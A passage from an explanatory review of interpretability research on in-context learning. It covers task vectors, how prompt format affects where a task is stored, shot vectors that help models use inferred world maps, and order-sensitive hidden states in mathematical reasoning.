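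The proof applies to linear attention, but a real model's later layers could use a vector to select a more complicated task. The sharp drop in accuracy on the mixed tasks suggests that they often don't. Some of these tasks are hard even with the full prompt, but case-changing isn't, and accuracy on it still fell by 45 points with the vector. Dong and colleagues got better results by inserting several vectors into a prompt that also contained demonstrations. With four demonstrations, this raised the average accuracy of a 13-billion-weight Llama on mixed tasks from 67.2 to 72.5 per cent. WILDA's adapter changes weights throughout the model, so the limit on a single vector doesn't apply to it.

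### How the prompt's format affects where the task is stored

Whether a model forms a task vector can depend on the format of its training prompts. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on tasks such as linear regression, where the model must infer a hidden linear function from pairs of inputs and outputs. A task vector formed in a three-layer model. Using the vector alone, the model had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions.

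This worked only when each output came directly after its input and the prompt began with a placeholder token. When Yang and colleagues put a marker between input and output, as the first work on task vectors did with large models, they found no task vector. They suggest that large models summarise the task at an arrow or similar marker because of what the marker means, while nothing leads a model trained only on numbers to do the same.

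Results from pretrained language models fit this idea. According to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), effective task and function vectors tend to appear only at the colons just before the answers. A vector extracted from another position may therefore not work as a task vector, even if the model performs the task well.

Even in the format that worked, the vectors in the small models were often weak and mixed with information from the query. In deeper models, the task seemed to spread over several layers. Yang and colleagues strengthened the vectors by adding a training loss term that penalises the model's errors when it works from the vector alone. The model then did about as well from the vector as with many demonstrations. So a compact and clean representation of the task is possible, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce one.

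### A shift in how the model uses its information

Some of what demonstrations do may not involve storing a task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) gave models a puzzle about a hidden map. Each point on a grid has the name of a fruit, and the prompt lists the fruits along a random walk. A few pairs of fruits then show a movement, two steps to the right, and the model has to apply it to another fruit. Each demonstration is a complete puzzle of this kind with the fruits in different places.

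More demonstrations made the answers more accurate, although the demonstrations contained no information about the map in the query. They didn't improve the model's representation of that map either. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's hidden states, identified neighbouring fruits about equally well with no demonstrations and with 32. The demonstrations seem to have helped the model use a map it had already inferred.

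Matsutani and colleagues call the average change in the hidden states of the random walk the shot vector. It was nearly orthogonal to the subspace where the probe found the map. That alone is weak evidence. The subspace usually has two dimensions, and even in the smallest model, whose hidden states have 2,560 dimensions, a random direction typically makes an angle of more than 88 degrees with any given two-dimensional subspace.

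Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality isn't enough and offer better evidence. Probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, so the directions that encode the map had changed. Compared with erasing a random subspace of the same size, erasing the map from the hidden states also reduced the probability of the right answer more when the prompt had demonstrations than when it didn't.

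The shot vector is therefore separate from the map, which is part of what the model needs to solve the puzzle. It is not necessarily separate from everything else related to the task, and Matsutani and colleagues distinguish it from a task vector. The shot vector also changes the tokens of the random walk, while a function vector usually changes only the last token. If demonstrations help partly by moving the map, a vector added at the end of the prompt may not reproduce their whole effect.

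### Accurate models can still represent order

Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, found signs that models don't discard the order of a problem's rules early on, even when their answers don't depend on it. The problems list rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, along with irrelevant ones, and ask for G(F(3)). Reordering the rules doesn't change the correct answer. Tao tested 16 models, each with 1 to 8 billion weights, on 100 problems in each of three settings, and presented every problem in the same 50 orders.

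For each order, Tao averaged the hidden states over the 100 problems to find a centre. The measure of how distinctly a model represents order is

(average squared distance of the 50 centres from the overall centre) / (average squared distance of each prompt from its own centre)

A high value means that the hidden states vary a lot with order compared with how much they vary between problems. Models with higher values tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation was 0.86 for two-step problems with four irrelevant chains of rules, 0.73 for two-step problems with seven, and 0.62 for three-step problems with four.

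The correlation might arise because larger models are better at both. After controlling for size, it remained statistically significant for the two-step problems but not for the three-step ones (0.47, p = 0.078). The 16 models also aren't fully independent, since some derive from the same earlier models. The measure itself may reflect superficial traces of position.

The correlation doesn't show that representing order makes a model more accurate, but there is a plausible reason it could. To work out G(F(3)), a model has to find one rule and then another, and keeping track of where each rule is may make this easier. If so, training that removed every trace of order from the hidden states could make the answers worse, even though the order doesn't affect the right answer.
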